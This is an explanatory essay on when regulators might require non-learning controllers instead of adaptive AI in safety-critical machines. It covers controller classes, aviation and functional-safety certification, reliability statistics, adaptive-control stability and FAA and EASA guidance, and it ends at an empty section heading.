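# When regulators should require non-learning controllers instead of adaptive AI

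## What is a non-learning controller?

A controller is the part of a machine that reads sensors and controls the motors, valves, brakes or pumps. Controllers hold airliners on course, stop trains, dose insulin and keep chemical plants at the right temperature. For most of the history of controllers, engineers fixed their behaviour before the machine entered service, and approval procedures developed around that practice. With machine learning, a computer derives the behaviour from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Engineers can train a controller before delivery and then leave it unchanged, or they can build one that keeps changing while it works. A requirement for "non-learning" controllers in dangerous machinery could forbid either practice or both, and that choice would determine which machines could stay in use.

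### The feedback loop

Cruise control in a car shows the basic parts. The driver sets a target speed. A sensor measures the actual speed, and the controller subtracts it from the target to get the error, then opens the throttle if the car is too slow and eases it if the car is too fast. The new throttle setting changes the speed, the sensor measures the changed speed, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this circle a feedback loop. In a common form the throttle command *u* is

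*u* = *k*₁ × (present error) + *k*₂ × (running sum of past errors)

where *k*₁ and *k*₂, called gains, are numbers that fix how hard the controller pushes back. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, describe what drivers noticed on a hill when Chrysler introduced the device in 1958: the car slows as the climb begins, recovers gradually as the running sum builds up, and runs slightly fast at the top.

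The speed and the running sum change on that hill, but the gains stay where an engineer set them. The device reacts and has a small memory, but it doesn't learn. Learning in service is any change to a controller's behaviour that the system itself makes from operating data, without a new approval. This device would be learning in service if it altered its own gains after a week of hilly roads.

### Four classes of controller

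A *designed controller* follows rules that engineers wrote, with nothing learned from data. Examples are cruise control and a household thermostat, even one that switches the heating off a little early to allow for the lag in the radiators.

A *frozen learned controller* learns its behaviour from training data before it enters service and does not change afterwards. For example, many cars brake automatically when a camera detects a pedestrian. Such a braking system is a frozen learned controller if the maker trained the recognition software in advance and installed the same fixed copy in every car. The software is usually a neural network, which consists of simple arithmetic units connected to one another. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights.

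A *bounded adaptive controller* adjusts a few parameters in service, within limits fixed in advance. For example, a heating controller might work out how long a house takes to warm up and start the boiler earlier or later, by no more than a set amount. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an aircraft version. Engineers establish a safe range for the parameter, and if the adapted value leaves that range, a monitor replaces it with a fixed value such as the midpoint. The engineers must also show that this sudden change does not upset the aircraft.

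An *open-ended learning controller* keeps learning while in service, with no fixed limit on how its behaviour may change. An example would be a household robot that kept finding new ways to move by trial and error for as long as its owner ran it. Wilkinson and colleagues mention networks that add new units to themselves during operation. Such a network may also grow until the computer can no longer finish the calculation in time.

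These distinctions depend on what an engineer needs to know to predict the machine's behavior. The engineer can predict a designed or frozen controller from its configuration and the conditions around it, but also needs the whole learning history to predict one that learns in service. Randomness has little to do with these distinctions. Wilkinson and colleagues dropped the word "deterministic" from their analysis because every physical system contains some noise and an adaptive one may or may not be deterministic.

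### Two rules under one name

"Require a non-learning controller" can mean *no learning in service* or *no learned component*. The first meaning allows frozen neural networks and follows the FAA's distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. The second forbids anything whose behaviour came from data, even if the learning ended before deployment.

| Class | Everyday example | "No learning in service" | "No learned component" |
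|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Cruise control | Allowed | Allowed |
| Frozen learned | Camera-based emergency braking | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Bounded adaptive | Heating that adjusts its start time | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Open-ended learning | Robot that keeps learning by trial and error | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Rules on bounded adaptive controllers need careful wording. These controllers arrive at their values from operating data, but engineers often write the adjustment formula by hand, so a clause aimed only at "trained models" would miss them.

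The two rules disagree about frozen networks, as an aircraft fuel gauge shows. Aircraft fuel tanks have awkward shapes, so engineers cannot write a simple formula that turns sensor signals into a fuel quantity. They conventionally use a very large lookup table, filled from a detailed computer model of the fuel system. Wilkinson and colleagues describe work by the firms Goodrich and Barron Associates, which used the same model to train a small neural network and then froze it. A ban on learned components would allow the table and forbid the network, though both encode the output of the same model and neither changes in flight. Because the network was frozen, Wilkinson and colleagues judged that its operation raised much the same concerns as that of the conventional gauge. The extra work was a mathematical analysis showing that the network gave no wild readings between the test points.

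In ordinary engineering, however, a designer can trace each low-level requirement to the one above it and explain why it is there. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that training breaks this chain, since nobody can trace thousands of weights to a requirement. The fuel gauge was also an easy case because engineers could check every answer against a trustworthy model. A camera network that looks for pedestrians has no comparable model, so the reassuring verdict on the gauge does not automatically apply to it.

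### Borderline cases

Aircraft respond differently to their controls at different speeds and altitudes, so one set of gains rarely suits a whole flight. In gain scheduling, engineers work out gains for many combinations of airspeed and altitude and store them in a table. The flight computer then picks the set that matches the current conditions. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, points out that at any constant flight condition the system is a classical controller, so engineers can test each set of gains at the condition they chose it for. A gain-scheduled controller is a designed controller under the definitions above.

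Sources disagree on whether gain scheduling is adaptive. Jacklin, who worked at NASA, calls it a partial form of adaptive control, and Åström and Hägglund (2006), in *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation*, count it among "adaptive techniques". Wilkinson and colleagues call it non-adaptive because it selects gains from a table without regard to how well the controller is performing. A regulation that banned "adaptive control" without defining it might ground aircraft whose controllers do not learn.

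A gain table can be unsafe even though it does not learn. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Gain Scheduling*, reproduce an example in which the controller has good stability margins for every constant value of the scheduling parameter but becomes unstable when that parameter oscillates steadily.

A Kalman filter is a harder case to place. It estimates something that sensors measure only noisily, such as an aircraft's position and velocity, by combining the measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves, as VectorNav, a maker of navigation sensors, explains. In simplified form each step is

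new estimate = model's prediction + *K* × (measurement − predicted measurement)

where *K* sets how much weight the measurement gets. In the version that Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, presents, the model and *K* stay fixed and only the estimate changes. The filter updates constantly without learning, much like the running sum in the cruise control. Yet the same lecture gives an equation of almost identical shape for estimating the parameters of a process, for instance how strongly it responds to a command. If engineers use those estimates to reset the controller's gains, they have built an adaptive controller.

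A controller's class therefore depends on whether the updated number describes the machine's present situation or governs how the controller responds to it, which the algebra alone does not settle. This distinction is partly a convention, since one can describe any learning controller as a fixed program with a large memory. It is much harder to maintain for AI agents that have frozen weights and a growing memory.

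Self-tuning industrial loops may or may not count as non-learning. Most use a PID controller, which is the cruise-control formula with a third term for how fast the error is changing. Since the early 1980s, makers have sold versions that tune themselves at the push of a button. In one method, the device disconnects the normal controller, switches the input back and forth until the process oscillates, calculates new gains from the size and period of the oscillation, and reconnects the controller. The gains then stay constant, so if a technician does this once, before approval, the controller does not learn in service. But Åström and Hägglund note that some kinds of auto-tuner often come with an option for continuous adaptation, in which the gains keep changing. With that option on and limits on the gains, the same device is a bounded adaptive controller, so an inspector would have to check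 the setting as well as the model number.

The stricter rule, a literal ban on learned components, would prohibit even an ordinary temperature controller that tunes itself at the press of a button, because its gains come from data. Hardly anyone would intend that, so the rule needs an exception for calibration, meaning fitting a few numbers in a formula that an engineer chose. The exception also needs a limit on how many numbers can be fitted.

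Engineers already tend to choose the simpler classes. Åström and Hägglund recommend constant gains where the process is constant and a gain table where it changes with something measurable. They reserve continuous adaptation for unpredictable changes, such as wear, fouling or variable raw material. Jacklin likewise reports that it is accepted good practice to use a non-adaptive design if one performs acceptably. For many machines, a ban on learning in service would therefore require only what designers already do. The ban would mainly affect machines whose conditions change unpredictably.

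### The vocabulary of safety

How much this matters depends on what the controller does. A *safety function* is a function whose failure can directly cause harm, such as emergency braking on a train. A *safe state* is a condition the machine can always enter without causing harm, such as a stopped train. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, so a controller that shuts down whenever its readings look wrong may be tolerable on a train but fatal on an aircraft. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, also observes that an aircraft in trouble may come down tens of kilometres away, whereas the organisers of a driverless-car trial can keep people off the course.

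*Safety integrity levels* (SILs) grade how dependable a safety function must be, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, limits dangerous failures of a function in continuous operation to an average of less than one per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and less than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

Civil aviation assigns software and electronics a *design assurance level* from A to E, based on the worst consequence of a failure: catastrophic for A, hazardous for B, major for C, minor for D and no safety effect for E. The level determines how much rigour the developer must apply. The level also depends on the aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a small drone, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

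*Assurance* is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to approve. It includes test results, analyses, design records and the reasoning that connects them to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Who writes the rules and who checks them

A regulator sets the legal requirements and grants approval, a standards body works out the technical detail, and an assessor examines a particular product against both. In American aviation, the regulator is the FAA, and RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations, publishes the flight-software standard, DO-178. The assessor is often a designated engineering representative, an engineer whom the FAA authorises to examine the evidence on its behalf. DO-178B, the version in force when Jacklin wrote, required verification plans but gave no measure of whether a plan was adequate, so the representative and the FAA had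 to use their own judgement.

Standards are formally voluntary, but less so in practice. The FAA told developers to follow DO-178B or show compliance by some other means. Jacklin says people generally treated the standard as a requirement because nobody had defined the other means. Ladkin writes that anyone claiming to follow a standard must fulfil its normative clauses, while its informative clauses only advise, but courts take both as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be.

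A standard can restrict learning in practice even if no statute does. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports that the first version of ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for aircraft products that use AI, will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples paired with the right answer. That limit would not make a learning controller illegal, but its maker would have no agreed procedure to follow.

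### Design rules and performance rules

Both versions of the non-learning requirement are *design rules*, which say "do not use X". A *performance rule* says "fail less often than Y", or more loosely "behave like this", and lets the maker choose how to comply. American airworthiness rules for aircraft systems are mostly performance rules. Wilkinson and colleagues cite one that requires heavy damping of an airliner's short-period oscillations, which typically means that they die away within a single swing. A gain table, a frozen network or an adaptive controller could each meet that requirement.

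Design rules are easier to check than performance rules. An inspector can look for the code that updates the controller's gains, or ask for proof that the maker has disabled it. But a design rule against learning forbids harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and would keep doing so even if learning controllers turned out to have the better safety record. Performance rules avoid this problem, but someone has to measure the performance, and trials alone aren't enough for the strictest requirements. SIL 4 requires an average of at least 100 million hours between dangerous failures, and a thousand machines running day and night would need more than eleven years to log that many hours. Assessors therefore rely heavily on indirect evidence about how the developers worked and what they analysed.

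A performance rule may exclude a technique as effectively as a ban if the technique cannot supply the evidence the rule requires. DO-178B neither prohibited adaptive software nor set special requirements for it. But Jacklin reports that, as of 2008, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for civil airspace, because developers and regulators had no settled way to show that one was safe.

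## Why is learning in service hard to certify?

Assessors approve a machine on evidence they can check before it enters service. Learning weakens that evidence in two ways. First, nobody can link a trained weight to a requirement, which is equally a problem for a learned controller whose weights are frozen. Second, a controller that keeps learning after approval is no longer the one the assessor examined.

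### From requirement to weight

Under DO-178C, the current version of the flight-software standard, developers keep a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code to the requirement that explains its presence. They can use this record to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover test routine that could move the rudder.

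Training produces no such record. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, explains that the training process and the weights replace source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither. As a result, engineers cannot search the weights for behaviour that nobody requested.

The same work argues that a neural network fails the standard's test of repeatability because its output is not deterministic. That is a poor objection to a frozen network, which normally gives the same output for the same input. The uncertainty is in how it will respond to inputs that nobody has tried.

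Developers of frozen networks have partly solved the traceability problem. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes software that separates the network's code from its weights. A code generator, which the developers have already shown to be reliable, produces the code from a formal model of the network's arithmetic. The weights form a "parameter data item", the standard's category for data that influence a program but are managed separately from its code. The code stays traceable, and the developers can justify the weights as a whole by their measured performance. This works only while the weights stay the same, because a controller that changed them in flight would be running on data that nobody had approved.

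Mathematical proof could supply some of what tracing cannot. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that Katz and colleagues proved exact safety properties of a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become drastically slower as the network grows, and *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. One successful proof is enough for a frozen network, but if the network learns in service, engineers would have to repeat the proof after every update or prove the property for every set of weights that the learning could reach.

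Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest treating a trained network as a statistical model with an error rate. The assessor would allot the network a share of the dangerous failures that the safety integrity level allows. The case for approval would then depend much more on measurement.

### What failure-free hours prove

Suppose a controller has run for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, and that such failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of a clean record is then e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

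e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = (ln 20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of catastrophic failures is below one in a billion per hour, the usual limit for airliners, an assessor needs 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation by one machine. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that even at this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

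A thousand trains with identical controllers, running day and night for a week, log 168,000 hours. If no controller fails, the bound on the failure rate is 3/168,000, or about 1.8 in 100,000 per hour, roughly 1,800 times the SIL 4 limit. Braband and Schäbe put the record needed for SIL 4 at 300 million failure-free hours, which these trains would take 34 years to log.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait for a first failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is about 1.1 million years with one copy being tested and 114 years with 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who begins with no opinion about the system. After *t* hours without failure, that observer should put the chance of another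 *t* hours without failure at one half.

This arithmetic holds only if λ stays the same. If the railway installs an update after the first week, the second week's trains may have a different failure rate. The update may well be an improvement, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time again, so the count goes back to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts test evidence only from the same version of the software. It adds that using evidence from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because engineers cannot explain how the models work.

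The maker of a frozen learned controller faces this problem at each retraining, much as the maker of designed software does at each release, but can choose to release rarely. A controller that learns continuously may not stay the same for even an hour. If each of the 1,000 trains learns from its own route, the railway has 1,000 different controllers, and the assessor can no longer simply add up their hours. Each train then has only its own 168 hours, which gives a bound of 1.8 in 100 per hour.

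A learning controller's failure rate may depend on how long it has been learning, so a first week without failures would be weak evidence about the same trains after five years. This problem remains even if the system under test is defined as the learning program, which stays fixed while its memory fills, so that hours from the whole fleet could count toward one system. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that when failure rates change, testers would have to estimate a separate rate for each point in the mission, after putting the system into a random state typical of that moment. That takes even more testing than estimating a constant rate, which was already infeasible.

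### Evidence from design

Designed flight software has not passed a three-billion-hour test either. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation standard of the time, which set no numerical limits for software errors because its writers did not trust the available methods of estimating them. Assessors relied on records of the developers' work. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

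The dispute over the standard has continued. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some people used the same arithmetic to defend the standard, arguing that it was right not to ask for a demonstration because nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini thought good practice was evidence that software may be free of faults, which is different from evidence of a particular failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines avoided the problem by never crediting safety-critical software with a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 per demand.

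So it would be a double standard to reject learning controllers only because they lack test hours. The decision should depend on how much other evidence the assessor has. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs and small steps from an earlier, trusted design. Training removes much of the assurance a simple design provides, because reviewers have no explicit design to read. Learning in service also removes the assurance that comes from changing a trusted design in small steps. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, note that established practice keeps changes to a safety-critical system few and well documented, whereas machine learning encourages frequent changes and leaves no documentation that could directly support verification.

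With a frozen network, reviewers lose some of the design evidence but can still use the test record. With an open-ended learning controller, they lose much of both. A bounded adaptive controller is easier to assess than these comparisons suggest. If engineers wrote its adjustment formula and set its limits, reviewers can still study the formula and the whole permitted range.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

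Statisticians have looked for a sound way to keep some of the evidence from years of safe operation after a small change, because discarding it all seems wasteful. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. The calculation then uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits those beliefs, so the resulting confidence is the lowest they allow.

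The most important belief is φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no less safe than the old one. Let *p* be the failure probability per trip that the regulator will tolerate, and ε a stricter value that the assessor has some prior reason to think both versions meet. After an extremely long clean record for the old version and *n* clean trips by the new one, the minimum confidence that the new version meets *p* is

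φ(1 − ε)^*n* / [φ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Before the new version has made any trips, *n* is zero and the expression equals φ, the assessor's confidence in the change itself. However long the old version ran safely, its record alone cannot raise the guaranteed confidence above φ. With φ at 90%, *p* at one in 1,000 and ε at one in 10,000, the new version needs about 830 clean trips of its own to reach 95%. The 3/*n* rule, which ignores the old record, would require 3,000. The saving depends on someone being able to justify the 90%.

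The formula also assumes that φ holds whatever the old version's true failure rate was. That is reasonable if the new version is the old one plus an independent monitor that can only add a safety action. But if the assessor knows only that systems of the new type are usually safer than those of the old type, then beyond some point, more success with the old version *lowers* the guaranteed confidence in the new one. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, and the assessor has no assurance that the new one is as good.

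Retraining can fail the "no less safe" condition even when it improves the controller. Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. They tested each version alone and then with an unchanging safety monitor that could trigger emergency braking. With extra vehicles on the road, the fifth version alone crashed 26% less often per kilometre than the second, but with the monitor active it crashed 18% more often. The monitor had prevented 75% of the second version's crashes but only 60% of the fifth's, because the fifth version's remaining mistakes were harder for the monitor to catch. The simulated car was far less safe than any real product, so the percentages do not transfer to real roads, but the experiment shows that an assessor cannot assume a better controller makes the whole machine safer.

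Old evidence loses much of its value when operating conditions change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions in one city. In that example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

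Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose a staged roll-out, in which a small fleet runs first and its safe operation justifies a larger one. A maker could do this with a frozen controller that it retrains once a year. If the controller changed every hour, someone would have to justify a new value of φ every hour. Software might be able to do this. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes tests that an agent's self-made update must pass to show that it is no worse than a baseline, but states that passing them does not rule out every failure mode.

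### A stability proof and its limits

A controller that adjusts itself can make a machine unstable. Engineers judge conventional loops partly by gain margin, the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable, and phase margin, which indicates how much delay the loop can tolerate. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, explains that these margins do not apply while a controller is adapting, but do once its parameters settle. Dydek calls the lack of such margins the chief practical obstacle to adaptive flight control.

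Mathematicians can still prove that some adaptive controllers are stable. Let *x* be a deviation that the controller should bring to zero, such as an error in heading, and let *x*′ be its rate of change. The machine obeys

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*

where *u* is the controller's command and *a* is a constant that nobody knows. If *a* is positive, the deviation grows when left alone. The controller pushes back with *u* = −*kx*, which gives *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*, so the deviation shrinks if *k* is greater than *a*. Since *a* is unknown, the controller keeps raising *k* for as long as there is a deviation:

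*k*′ = γ*x*²

The positive number γ sets the speed of learning. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and never increases. Choose any constant *K* greater than *a*, and define

*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − *K*)²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is

*V*′ = *xx*′ + (*k* − *K*)*k*′/γ = (*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *K*)*x*² = −(*K* − *a*)*x*²

This is never positive, so *V* never exceeds its starting value, and *x* and *k* both stay within bounds. *V* also cannot fall below zero, so the sum of *x*² over all time (its integral) is finite. Because *x* changes at a limited speed, it could not keep returning to some fixed distance from zero without making that sum infinite. So *x* settles at zero and *k*, which can only rise, levels off, without the controller using the values of *a* or *K*.

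Now add a steady disturbance *d*, such as a constant crosswind:

*x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x* + *d*

If *k* levelled off, *x* would settle at *d*/(*k* − *a*), which is not zero, so *k* would start to rise again. *k* therefore grows without limit, which engineers call parameter drift. For large *k*, the deviation *x* is about *d*/*k*, and solving *k*′ = γ*d*²/*k*² shows that *k* grows roughly as (3γ*d*²*t*)^(1/3) after time *t*. The deviation shrinks as *k* grows, so the controller appears to an operator to be improving.

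A huge *k* does no harm in these equations, but they leave out the time a real machine's motors take to respond and the bending of its structure. Suppose *a* is zero and the command passes through two lags of a tenth of a second each. A standard stability test then shows that the loop is unstable once *k* exceeds 20. With γ and *d* both equal to 1, *k* drifts to 20 in about 44 minutes. The deviation then oscillates more and more widely, which makes *k* rise faster.

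Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT made this weakness famous in the early 1980s. They simulated a machine that behaved almost exactly like its designers' simple model but had two fast responses that the model left out. A fixed feedback gain above about 17 would have made the machine unstable. Under a constant command with a small oscillating disturbance, adaptive controllers that had been proved stable drifted until the loop became unstable. The proofs were correct but covered only machines that matched the model.

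Engineers have several standard repairs, and each requires some knowledge in advance:

- A *dead zone* stops the learning when the deviation is small. In the example above, a dead zone of 0.1 stops *k* at about 10, which is safe. If the disturbance is three times as strong as expected, *k* does not stop before 30, and the loop has already become unstable.
- *Leakage* adds a term that constantly pulls *k* back towards zero, as in *k*′ = γ*x*² − σ*k*. This prevents endless drift. But if *a* is positive, the deviation no longer settles at zero even without a disturbance, because the controller needs some deviation to keep *k* from leaking away.
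- *Projection* holds *k* between fixed limits, which makes the device a bounded adaptive controller. The engineers must know a range that contains a workable gain and no dangerous one.

Testing each constant gain within the limits is not enough because, as with a gain table, the controller can be safe at every fixed setting and unstable when the setting oscillates. Dydek therefore calculated margins numerically for the period of adaptation, using a simulated X-15, the research aircraft whose adaptive controller played a part in a fatal crash in 1967. For neural networks that adapt in flight, Ladkin quotes two NASA researchers who described the approach in 2010 as Monte Carlo simulation, meaning large numbers of randomised runs. These runs are also test evidence, with the usual limits on what it can prove.

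A frozen network can also make a control loop unstable, but its weights cannot drift, so a stability result from before approval stays valid as long as the machine and its surroundings match the analysis.

### Replaying an accident

After an accident, investigators need to replay the event. They feed the recorded sensor readings into the same controller, check that it issues the same commands, and then change one thing at a time. Terrosi and colleagues did this with simulated crashes, recording each drive without the safety monitor and replaying it with the monitor's braking enabled only for the last two seconds, to see whether the monitor would have prevented the crash. Repeating the whole drive with the monitor on would not have answered the question, because one false alarm could slow the car enough for it to avoid the hazard altogether.

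To replay an accident involving a designed or frozen controller, investigators need the software version, the recorded inputs and the contents of any short-term memory, such as the running sum in a cruise control. If the controller learns in service, they also need its learned values at the moment of the accident, which makes a replay requirement such as the French rail authority's harder to meet. The one-gain controller above would add only one number to each record, but a network with 10 million weights of four bytes each, updated ten times a second, would produce about 1.4 terabytes an hour. The recorder could instead store the last approved weights and every input since, so that investigators could repeat the learning. That works only if their computer exactly reproduces every rounding and every random choice, possibly over months of operation.

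Even with a frozen network, investigators who replay a recorded event may establish that the network failed to recognise a pedestrian and still not know why, because they have no design to consult. But every copy has the same weights, so the regulator knows which machines to withdraw and can test the maker's correction on the same recording. If each machine has learned separately, the regulator has to examine the others one by one to find out whether they share the fault.

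## How does aviation treat learning components?

Aviation authorities approve software based on the harm it could cause. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or gave a wrong output. A bad recommendation from a cockpit program that suggests cruising altitudes wastes fuel, and the pilot can ignore it, so the failure is minor. A false nose-down command from the autopilot just before landing could kill everyone on board, so it is catastrophic. The engineers then identify which equipment could cause each failure and assign its software a design assurance level, which in this example is D for the altitude program and A for the autopilot.

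DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011, lists 71 objectives that the developer must meet at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Some of these objectives set how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. For a program that sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the level C tests must run every statement, so one test with the aircraft low and the wheels up is enough. At level B the tests must also produce both outcomes of the decision, which adds a test where the alarm stays silent. At level A they must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes three tests: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up.

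Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, is almost useless for a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). At level D, however, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor detailed requirements for the code. Developers test the program against its top-level requirements, which they can also do with a trained network. Much of the evidence that training makes unavailable is therefore not required at level D.

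### The FAA's roadmap

In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA set out an approach to machine learning that separates *learned AI*, which stays the same in operation, from *learning AI*, which keeps changing during operation. Some engineers call these offline and online learning, but the FAA avoided those terms because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

For learned AI, the developer completes the safety assurance before the system enters service. The developer may train a better version on data recorded in flight, but must repeat the assurance for each new version, which limits how quickly updates can come. The FAA expects its present regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they are performance rules, which require the maker to show that the equipment does its job and that any failures are tolerable. However, the FAA lacks guidance on how to show this for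 a trained network.

The roadmap has much less on learning AI. The FAA writes that since nobody could approve every version, assurance would have to "address the learning itself". The system might learn something false, or something that does not generalise, and become less safe than when it was approved. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic and a lower priority. In 2024 it expected the subject to stay at the earliest stage of readiness for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027. For learned systems in highly critical functions, it thought internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years.

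The FAA adds that learning systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. It does not describe how recurrent certification would work, but two forms seem possible. In the first, the aircraft collects data but keeps flying the old version until an examiner approves the new one. This is the learned-AI procedure with frequent updates. In the second, the controller changes between examinations, so passengers fly with versions that nobody has examined.

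A controller that keeps learning in service and is checked periodically would resemble an airline pilot, who learns on the job and takes regular proficiency checks. But the FAA wants engineers to treat AI as an algorithm, not as a human, partly because it malfunctions differently. A pilot who passes a check is unlikely to fly completely differently a month later. An examiner would need comparable assurance about the controller, such as a proven limit on how far it can change between checks.

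The FAA plans to begin with functions whose failure would be minor, and to gain early experience on experimental aircraft and small drones. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe an early case that fits this plan, the company's real version of the altitude program. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network, which is at level D because the pilot makes the decision. The company gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data, along with test results. The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle novel questions project by project.

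General policy has been slower to appear. The roadmap scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft memo on machine learning for the end of 2024, and papers on specific uses for early 2026. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, although the FAA publishes its final policies elsewhere. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries out Overarching Properties on an example at level A, the most critical level. In this approach, the developer argues that the specification captures what people want, that the product meets it, and that nothing else in the product does unacceptable harm, instead of following a fixed list of objectives. The FAA considers the absence of unacceptable harm the hardest of the three to show for AI.

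### The European route

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance, whereas the FAA began with individual projects. In its *Concept Paper Issue 2* of March 2024, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Developers first define the conditions in which the model will work. For a camera that finds runways, these could include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The developers then collect data that represent those conditions and divide the data into independent sets for training, tuning and the final test. After training, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not degraded it.

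One of EASA's objectives calls for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data. In a simple textbook version, engineers test a finished model on *n* independent cases and find an error rate *e*. With 95% confidence, the true error rate under the same conditions is below

*e* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With 100,000 test images, the added margin is about 0.4 percentage points. That may be small enough for advice to a pilot, but it is far too large for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Sharper formulas shrink the margin when errors are rare, but not enough for such a function. As with failure-free hours, the result covers only the version the engineers tested.

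EASA acknowledged that it did not yet have ways to meet some objectives at the highest levels. It therefore said it would initially accept no machine learning at level A or B, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. It left generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, for later editions.

The same paper advises developers to keep models under strict version control, so that only tested and approved ones enter service, and to look for drift in recorded data. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise describe EASA as scrutinizing static models trained offline. EASA also sorts AI into levels, from assistance to advanced automation, by how much authority the system has. The level doesn't determine whether a system learns in service, since a fully autonomous drone can run on frozen weights and a program that only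 advises a pilot could keep learning.

EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* make Issue 2 the basis for this work, so the drafters started from guidance written for fixed models. Article 15 of the AI Act, by contrast, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn in service, and requires their makers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation.

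The rules were still unfinished in late 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that comments on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The second proposal had not appeared by September.

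In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third edition of the concept paper, which it says adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA, 2026). EASA could accept reinforcement learning without accepting learning in service, because a developer can complete all the trial-and-error learning in a simulator, freeze the result and submit it for approval.

### The industry standard

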